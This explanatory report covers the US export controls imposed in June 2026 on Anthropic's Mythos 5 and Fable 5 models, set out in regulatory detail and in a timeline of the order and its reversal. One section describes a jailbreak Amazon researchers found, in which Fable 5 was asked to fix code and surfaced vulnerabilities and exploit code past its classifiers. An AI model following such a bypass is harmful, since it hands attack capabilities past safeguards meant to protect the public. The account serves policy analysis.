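# Export Controls on Frontier AI Models and the Regulation of Model Releases

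## How US export controls work and what counts as a model release

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who abroad may have them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied such controls to the use of two AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, made by the American company Anthropic. That raised the question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from someone in another country or from a foreign national on US soil. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this question as unsettled.

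The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for the controls. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, the act lets the president regulate exports of technologies and other items, and requires the president to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly cover dual-use items, meaning civilian products that also have some military value. The State Department controls arms exports, and the Treasury runs most sanctions. The EAR do not apply to items that another agency exclusively controls.

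### The steps an exporter takes

BIS's *Part 732*, a guide within the regulations, lists the questions for an exporter to answer, in order: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For example, a mining company in Chile might order a gravity meter, which geologists use to look for ore, from a firm in Colorado that makes them.

The firm first has to find out whether its product is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. It almost certainly is, because under BIS's *Part 734* the phrase covers every item in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is now. It also covers some foreign-made goods, if they contain enough controlled American content (the usual threshold is 10 or 25 percent of the value, depending on the destination) or if their makers relied on certain American technology. An "item" can be a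 physical commodity, software or "technology", which here means information, such as a blueprint, that somebody needs to develop, produce or use another item.

Being subject to the EAR does not mean needing a license, and most things that are subject to them can go to most places without one. There is also a way out that matters a good deal for AI. Software and technology fall outside the EAR once their owner has published them, that is, made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting a file on an open website is enough. (BIS makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that drive a machine tool to make a gun.)

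The next step is to classify the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, and each entry on it has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. For example, gravity meters are in ECCN 6A007. The 6 stands for lasers and sensors, one of ten categories set out in BIS's *§ 738.2 Commerce Control List (CCL) structure*, and the A stands for equipment. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99, which covers ordinary consumer and industrial goods. Exporters may classify their own products or ask BIS, which must answer. A firm that misclassifies a product is not excused for exporting it without a required license.

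In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to this list as ECCN 4E091. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. As Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* explains, the entry covered closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Four months later the Trump administration told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and announced its rescission. GAO found in May 2026 that Commerce had only begun the process of repeal and that the rule remained legally in effect, though many commentaries, including the Harvard Law Review essay, have described it as rescinded. In August 2026 Part 734 still contained the rule's provision on model weights. The control on weights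 has therefore remained in the regulations, but nobody enforces it. Access to the two Anthropic models, however, was not subject to any export restriction before June, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Once the Colorado firm has the ECCN, it checks whether a sale to Chile needs a license. Each entry on the list gives reasons for control, which for 6A007 are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The firm looks these up in the Country Chart, a grid with countries on one axis and reasons on the other. If there is an X in any of the relevant cells for Chile, the sale needs a license unless an exception applies. The chart does not cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, which have their own rules, and it does not apply to EAR99 goods.

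An item that clears the earlier questions may still be restricted because of the last two, which concern the end user and the end use. BIS maintains an Entity List of organizations that it regards as risky, and in most cases an exporter needs a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, even ordinary goods. Other rules restrict exports for particular purposes, such as weapons proliferation or military intelligence. Many of these rules depend on what the exporter knows, and BIS defines knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials may infer from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". If the Chilean buyer asks for delivery to a missile laboratory, the firm cannot protect itself by not asking why. BIS can also impose a license requirement directly by sending a company an is-informed letter, telling it that it now needs a license for specified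 transactions. The June order was an is-informed letter.

A firm whose export requires a license may be able to use a License Exception, which allows the export without a license under set conditions. Exceptions are generally unavailable when the license requirement is based on the end user or end use. If no exception applies, the firm applies to BIS for a license. If BIS intends to deny the application, it sends the applicant a letter explaining why, then denies it 45 days after the letter's date unless it accepts the applicant's rebuttal. Exporting without a required license can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

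### Exports, foreign persons and deemed exports

An export, in the plain sense, is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, whatever the method. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's staff, counts courier parcels, items in a traveler's luggage, emails, video calls and downloads from the cloud. The Colorado firm exports its gravity meter when it hands the instrument to a courier for Chile.

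A reexport happens when the item moves from one foreign country to another, for example when the Chilean company sends the instrument to its mine in Peru. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, as when the company sells the instrument to a competitor in Santiago or keeps it but uses it for a new purpose. BIS's *Guidance on reexports* advises foreign owners that a US-origin item subject to the EAR stays subject to them however many times it changes hands.

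A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. A Korean exchange student in Ohio, for example, is a foreign person, but would not be if she had a green card. The term also includes foreign governments and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If the Colorado firm hires a Brazilian engineer on a work visa and shows her its production drawings, the EAR treats this as an export to Brazil, even though the drawings never left the office. The firm needs any license it would need to send them there. Under the general policy in BIS's *Deemed exports*, a person with more than one nationality is classified by their most recent citizenship or permanent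 residence, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became Canadian counts as Canadian.

Two details of the definition matter especially for AI. Deemed exports cover source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which a computer runs. A release also requires that the foreign person learn something, either through an inspection that reveals the technology or code or through a spoken or written exchange of it. Looking at a drawing can reveal technology in this way, and the dispute over the June order centers on whether chatting with a model can too.

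### Four ways a model reaches people

A developer can let people use a model in four ways, and these differ in what the recipient ends up holding. (An API, or application programming interface, is a connection through which a customer's own software sends prompts to the model.)

| Form of release | What the recipient holds | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal staff use | An account on the company's systems; for some engineers, the weights | Yes, though not what a person has copied or learned |
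| Access for selected partners | An account and the replies received | Yes, partner by partner |
| Public access by app or API | An account and the replies received | Yes, for everyone at once, but not past replies |
| Publication of the weights | The model itself | No |

A control on model weights would first affect a company's internal use, even though this seems the mildest kind of release because the company has launched nothing. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) says weights fit export law most cleanly because they are the technology itself. When customers use a model through an API, its weights stay on the provider's servers, so a control on weights alone would not affect those customers. It would instead restrict employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein notes that some of these employees may be the researchers needed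 to fix the fault that worried the government.

Access for selected partners became prominent in late June 2026. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex to its letter. On the same day, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's memo *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another developer opened its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Arrangements like these usually let partners only send prompts and receive replies, and the provider can close their accounts. If a partner received a copy of the weights to run on its own machines, the provider could sue over a breach of contract but could not shut off the model.

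A provider can shut off public access quickly. Anthropic withdrew both models from every user within hours of the June order. But a provider cannot recall replies it has already sent, so a user who received working attack code can keep it. A model's abilities can also leak through distillation, in which somebody sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. The government could use this point to argue that access amounts to a transfer of technology. However, distillation is laborious and produces an imitation rather than the original weights.

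A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. It can delete its download page but not the copies others have made, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. Yet export law restricts this form of release less than any other. Published software and technology are outside the EAR, and even the unenforced entry for weights covers only closed ones. This makes some sense, since a license requirement does little good once a file is available worldwide, and the exclusion also protects the free exchange of information. But it is awkward for anyone who wants export controls to contain dangerous capabilities. A developer that posts its weights but forbids users to pass them on may not have "published" them in the regulatory sense, so the exclusion might not apply.

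### What makes a release regulated

Governments can influence a launch without regulating it, by asking a favor, for instance, or by threatening to take their business elsewhere. To tell these cases apart, this report uses a yardstick of its own, which no statute contains. A regulated release is a launch to which some or all of six elements apply:

1. A trigger, meaning a fact about the model or the launch that brings the rules into play.
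2. A duty to notify the authorities.
3. A review standard against which they judge the model.
4. A power to refuse, or to delay the launch or attach conditions.
5. A penalty for launching anyway.
6. An appeal to somebody other than the official who refused.

Drug approval in the United States has all six. The trigger is a company's wish to sell a new drug. The company must file an application with its trial results, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the evidence shows that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. The agency can refuse. A company that sells the drug anyway risks prosecution and seizure of its stock. A company that disagrees with the refusal can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

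Export licensing shares several of these elements, but it has a different trigger. A drug company needs approval before it sells a drug to an American, but under Part 734, a company that passes software or technology to a US citizen inside the United States is not exporting it, however dangerous it is. Export law can stop a public launch only because the public includes foreign persons, and only if letting them use a model counts as an export.

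## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic began restricting access to its most capable models two months before the government did. In April 2026 it introduced Mythos, which could find unknown software weaknesses and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the general public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first let 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic called this program Project Glasswing. It then admitted about 40 more American software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

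Foreign governments and businesses wanted Mythos for the same purpose. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. News reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this firm, a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut the firm off without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before the public launch, which would mean that some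 officials wanted them before anyone had found a fault in the public model.

### The launch and Amazon's warning

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), one particularly important safeguard is a set of classifiers. These smaller AI systems monitor a conversation and block the reply when a user asks for something that could help a cyberattack. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving a safety margin between what they allowed and what was clearly dangerous.

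According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards before the launch. It is less certain how far the government agreed to the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says that it told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. In a Reuters story published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company went further and said that the government had actually approved the release. Both claims come from Anthropic's side.

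Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials, who encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up during a call about something else. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article, cites a person who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of other companies' models worried him too. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

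### Friday, June 12

By Friday morning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were involved. They met with other officials and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials told Cai and Haslett that Amodei was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called that claim "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes.

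An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Amodei spoke with about half a dozen senior officials on three calls. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the same risk as one that removed all the safeguards. The officials, who had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings, felt they had "proof". According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of the Politico article, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

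The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m. Some later accounts, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attribute the 90-minute deadline to the letter. The earliest detailed reports place the deadline in the 1 p.m. call, so it had expired almost three hours before the letter arrived. The letter took effect immediately.

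### The terms of the letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Amodei. Until Bloomberg published it on June 16, most people knew it only through Anthropic's summary and press descriptions. It applied to only two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before it could export or reexport either model or transfer it within a foreign country. The requirement also covered deemed exports and deemed reexports, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce used the usual EAR definitions of these terms, so the order covered sending a model abroad, moving it between or within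 foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

The requirement applied to "any destination worldwide" and to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. If using a model counts as exporting it, as Commerce assumed, an American working in Paris had to be covered by a license because she was abroad, and so did a Korean student in Ohio because he was a foreign person. Anthropic described the order as a ban on "foreign nationals", including its own employees. That is slightly too broad, because an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco with a green card could lawfully have kept using the models, while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

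Lutnick had imposed a license requirement, which had the same immediate effect as a ban because Anthropic had no license on the evening of June 12. Anthropic could apply for one through BIS's online portal, mentioning the letter in its application. The requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

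According to Mayer Brown, he cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether either provision covers the use of a model on its provider's servers.

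Bloomberg reported that Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that he had warned of military-intelligence users obtaining the models. Both reports can be right, because he named the risk that the regulation requires but, as Harvard Law Review points out, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic complained the same evening that the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern.

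### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said it shut the models down worldwide because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An online service can usually estimate where a customer is and block whole countries, and Anthropic already blocked access from inside China. Blocking every foreign country would have dealt with most of the destinations in the letter, but not with foreign persons in the United States, whose status depends on passports and immigration papers that a chatbot company does not normally collect. Business accounts are even harder to check, because Anthropic may know which company holds an account without knowing which of that company's employees or customers are typing the prompts.

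The company said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and a wrong guess about any of them could have been a violation. Turning the models off was the only safe way to comply that night. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have been able to check users' documents and keep serving Americans, though that would have been a lot of work.

Officials probably did not see the shutdown as an unwanted side effect, since they had spent the afternoon asking Anthropic to take the model down for everybody. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. The order produced the shutdown that officials had failed to get by phone, though this does not prove that Commerce worded it for that purpose.

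### The two accounts

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave the fullest on-the-record version of the government's case in a June 13 post on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening, where he says this is what he believes after talking with people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand. Most of the other detail from the administration comes from unnamed officials, including those in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic gave its view of the bypass in public statements, but its version of the phone calls also comes largely from unnamed sources.

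| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass expose? | The cyber capabilities of Mythos (Sacks); all of them (unnamed officials, in Fox Business) | A few minor flaws that people already knew about (company statement) |
| What did officials ask for? | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Sacks) | Withdraw within 90 minutes, with no details given (unnamed source) |
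| How did Anthropic respond? | Amodei refused (Sacks) | It never refused to fix a problem (unnamed source) |
| Did Chinese access play a part? | Yes, in part (unnamed source, in Tom's Hardware) | Officials did not raise it when discussing the jailbreak (company spokesperson) |

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the bypass method essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which is routine work for people who defend computer systems. The model found a small number of simple vulnerabilities, and the company said other public models could find them without any bypass. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Its earlier statement had not mentioned this.

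Anthropic then repeated the work with other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much smaller Anthropic model. If a Chinese model could do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would not have kept this ability from China. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

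Officials could answer that one small bypass being harmless does not rule out more serious ones, and that the danger lay in what the next bypass might expose. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so someone who defeated all of Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos, which Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. The company also expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

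This worry is fair, but it applies from the day of launch and depends little on what Amazon found. Anthropic had said openly that it could not make Fable 5 immune to jailbreaks. It planned to keep successful ones narrow or expensive, watch for attacks and shut them down, and it kept customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists say no developer knows how to build. Anthropic warned that applying such a standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

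Anthropic's account of the bypass is more convincing. The company named the models it tested and described the results, whereas the claim that Amazon had unlocked all of Mythos's abilities comes from anonymous officials. Commerce also lifted the controls after Anthropic built a fix aimed at a single technique, which would be strange if the safeguards had failed completely.

Both sides accept that Amodei did not withdraw the model when officials asked, though they disagree about whether he refused. With a 90-minute deadline running, officials could honestly take a request for more time and information as a refusal, even if the person asking did not mean it as one. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Of the two options Sacks named,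 fixing the model or withdrawing it, the first was not realistic that afternoon, since Anthropic and the government were still working on the problem two weeks later. But Anthropic could have suspended Fable 5 for a weekend while it investigated, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order.

The suspicion about Chinese access is harder to assess. Semafor, as summarized by Tom's Hardware, attributed it to one person familiar with the matter. The suspicion fits the letter better than the jailbreak does, because Lutnick's legal ground was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The documents establish the times, the terms of the order and the existence of Amazon's report, but no public record shows what anyone said on the calls or which concern mattered most to Lutnick.

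### Negotiations and the June 26 exemption

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, with Cairncross present. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Wednesday Amodei and President Trump sat at the same table at the G7 summit in France, where Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. An Anthropic customer sued the government the following week.

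Amodei took a hands-off role in the later talks. People close to the talks told Bloomberg that this had reduced friction, according to The Next Web (2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick instead. Lutnick addressed his second letter, sent on June 26, to Brown.

That letter removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 only for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American organizations, including major companies and government agencies. Including their foreign employees avoided the problem that had caused the shutdown, because Anthropic only had to know which organization it was dealing with and nobody had to sort employees by nationality.

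Lutnick left Fable 5 out and wrote that the other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Oddly, this meant that Anthropic's foreign engineers could now use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but still needed a license for Fable 5, the version designed for the public. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list of organizations at any time.

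### The June 30 withdrawal and its conditions

The order was fully reversed by June 30, 18 days after it was issued, but the reversal happened in two steps, so accounts differ over whether it was partial or full. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes a partial restoration on June 26 and a full lifting of the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a June 30 post in which Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Anthropic then no longer needed a license to export, reexport or transfer either model.

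It was also conditional. In his letter of the same day, Lutnick listed three commitments that Anthropic had made. According to Spencer Fane's summary, the company would actively look for and address security risks, help officials develop protocols and standards for its current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter does not define such a failure or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal before Commerce acts again.

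Anthropic set out its side of the arrangement in more detail:

- It will give government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test both the models and the safeguards before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests.
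- It will work toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued existing work, since Anthropic and government bodies had been testing models together for nearly two years. The company also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June 12, they would at least have been using the same criteria when they disagreed.

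The most immediate change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, its view is hard to reconcile with the case for the original order.

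Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's own services, with access through the big cloud companies to follow. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. On June 30 only a set of US organizations had it, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when to restore access for the other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, although it no longer needed a license to do so. The restored Fable 5 was also a little less useful than the version launched on June 9, because its new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

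## Whether access to a model is an export

In his June letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick treated two models as controlled items and their use as an export. Mayer Brown considers both steps new. Commerce had put model weights on its control list, but never a model itself, and it had consistently told companies that remote use of software was not an export.

Whether Lutnick was right depends on what is treated as the export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities: the model's weights, its outputs (the replies it produces), and access to the running model.

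An older kind of export helps to separate a model's weights, its outputs and access to it. Suppose an engineer at the gravity-meter firm in Colorado keeps a cabinet of production drawings, and a man in Chile phones her. If she mails him the drawings, which are like the weights, she has exported them. If she reads him the measurements over the phone, she has exported the measurements, which are like the outputs. Access is like having a phone that Chileans can call. That alone exports nothing, even though she might one day tell a caller something she shouldn't.

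A control on a model's weights fits the export rules well, but a control on its outputs fits them only for some replies. A control on access to the model probably needs a rule that BIS has not written.

### The weights

For a license requirement to apply, somebody has to send the weights abroad or release them to a foreign person.

Emailing a file of model weights to Toronto is enough to count as sending them abroad. This matters even to companies that never give customers the weights. In the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS noted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A company that copies its weights to a data center in Montreal has exported them to Canada, even if it owns the building.

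According to the same document, BIS chose to control weights because training a new set can be much harder than reproducing a model's architecture and supporting code, which are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. BIS also chose weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere immediately.

A lab could argue that model weights are software rather than technology, which matters because the deemed export rule excludes object code. BIS listed weights under technology on its control list, but it also described AI models as "software programs". Weights look much like object code because computers use them and humans can't read them. If they are object code, a lab in San Francisco can give them to a foreign engineer in the same office without exporting them, but emailing them to Toronto would still be an export.

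This objection has become stronger since BIS deleted the entry that classified weights as technology. But whoever holds the weights has everything the model can do, and even Harvard Law Review, which is skeptical of the June order, accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release. (The EAR's definition of technology does mention "models", but Mayer Brown points out that this wording dates from 1996 at the latest and had nothing to do with AI.)

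### ECCN 4E091 and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration created ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, a week before leaving office. It lasted 22 months, and BIS never enforced it. The rule required a license to send the covered weights to any country (BIS, 2025). BIS would presume against granting one if the recipient or its parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed places, such as Canada, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from the listed places could receive weights without a license if they met security conditions. The control also covered weights trained abroad on certain American-controlled chips, including fine-tuned versions.

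The entry exempted open weights. It also excluded any model trained with less computing than would be needed to match the most capable published model, so the set of controlled models could shrink each time someone published a stronger open model.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The instruction not to enforce it came two days earlier, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Commerce's press release then caused a misunderstanding that lasted more than a year. GAO found that the web version said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. Commerce later confirmed to GAO that it had only initiated one.

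Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both wrongly treat the rule as already repealed by June 2026. Rozenshtein dates the repeal to President Trump's return to office, and Harvard Law Review uses it to explain why Commerce could not have relied on the control list. A more likely reason is that the entry covered only weights, so it did not help officials who wanted to stop people from using a model.

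The actual repeal came on November 19, 2026, five months after the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed 4E091, the listed control on exporting model weights, along with most of the Diffusion Rule, as part of a new rule on chips. Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR, like any other item of US origin. But unless another entry on the list covers them, they now presumably count as EAR99, and most exports of them need no license unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted.

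BIS could create another classification. Mayer Brown suggests using the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control while it works out a permanent classification. BIS could define the models of concern there by their technical characteristics, so that all developers would know which ones were covered.

### Foreign staff at AI labs

Deemed exports matter more to AI labs than to most companies because so many of their researchers are foreign nationals. For example, an engineer from India who debugs training runs at a San Francisco lab on a work visa can't do her job without handling weights. If weights are controlled technology, letting her handle them is an export to India, and the lab has to get a license or keep her away from the files.

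The Diffusion Rule dealt with this problem by exempting deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 listed places, whatever their nationality. The Indian engineer would not have needed a license, though a visiting researcher might have.

The June 12 letter had no such exemption and covered more people. Lutnick restricted use of the models as well as possession of the weights, so a foreign lawyer or salesperson at Anthropic who had never seen a weights file also lost access. Rozenshtein warns that even a control on weights alone would, over time, make it very hard for American labs to hire the foreign researchers they depend on. Anthropic's foreign staff got their access back within three weeks. But BIS has since deleted the Diffusion Rule's exemption along with the control, so if it writes another letter about weights, foreign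 staff will have only the protection that letter gives them.

### The outputs

A model's reply is clearly sent from the provider's servers to the user, but it is harder to say whether export law controls that reply. Under ECRA, information counts as technology only if it is "necessary" for making or using some other item. Rozenshtein finds the same word in the EAR, whereas Mayer Brown says the regulations use "required". With either word, the reply has to be linked to a particular controlled item.

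Some outputs would have that link. Rozenshtein's example is one that helps an adversary carry out cyberattacks, since the EAR cover some equipment and software made for this purpose. If a security consultant in Virginia emailed a foreign client instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, that would be an export of technology. There seems to be no good reason to exempt the same instructions because a model wrote them.

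Most replies have no such link. BIS states that information outside the definition of technology is, with a minor exception, not subject to the EAR at all, which disposes of French lessons, tax advice and nearly everything else people ask a chatbot for. A reply that only repeats published information is also outside the regulations. (A new attack that a model works out from published facts is a different matter, because nobody has published the attack.)

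Another problem with using this theory to defend the June order is that Lutnick did not rely on it. He required a license for two models and mentioned no category of replies. Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown both note that he never identified the controlled items that the models would help somebody make or use. Harvard Law Review adds that a control on the models to prevent dangerous replies concerns information that does not exist yet. A reply can't be exported before the model produces it.

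Rozenshtein sees a way for Commerce to argue from controlling outputs to restricting access. If Anthropic's safeguards could not be relied on to block dangerous replies, the only sure way to keep those replies from foreigners was to keep foreigners off the model. This argument depends on how good the safeguards were, which is disputed. Practicality also favors the government, because BIS could never classify millions of replies a day before Anthropic sent them. The difficulty of enforcing a control on outputs would be a good reason for Congress or BIS to create a control on access, but it does not make access an export.

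Mayer Brown offers a narrower reading of the June letter, in which BIS was worried about what these models could produce for attackers and was not claiming power over AI models in general. If so, BIS could have required a license only for specified kinds of output and let Anthropic decide whether to block those replies or the users. That requirement would have been easier to defend, and it would not have affected foreign users with ordinary requests, such as a Canadian asking for help with a spreadsheet.

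### Access and the meaning of "release"

The legal test for access depends on where the user is. For a user in Toronto, BIS must show that an item left the United States. The model's reply did leave, but the model stayed on the server. For a foreign person in Ohio, BIS must show a release, which requires that the user learned something of the technology or source code itself. According to Harvard Law Review, a user of Fable 5 never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

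BIS adopted its current definition of "release" in June 2016. According to Harvard Law Review, the agency said at the time that "merely seeing an item briefly" was not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" was not one either, because it reveals nothing. For example, giving a foreign janitor a key to a drawing office would not by itself release the drawings. Commerce's position in June was closer to treating such access as a release.

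The agency's advice on cloud computing, which the law firm Wiley traces in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), supports the same conclusion. In January 2009, BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014. BIS has also taken the position that a company exports nothing when it runs a program on an American server and lets foreigners use it, provided that they can't download it and don't receive any code, license key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown also cites a 2011 opinion and says that companies across the industry have relied on all three. They were still on the BIS website when the June order came out.

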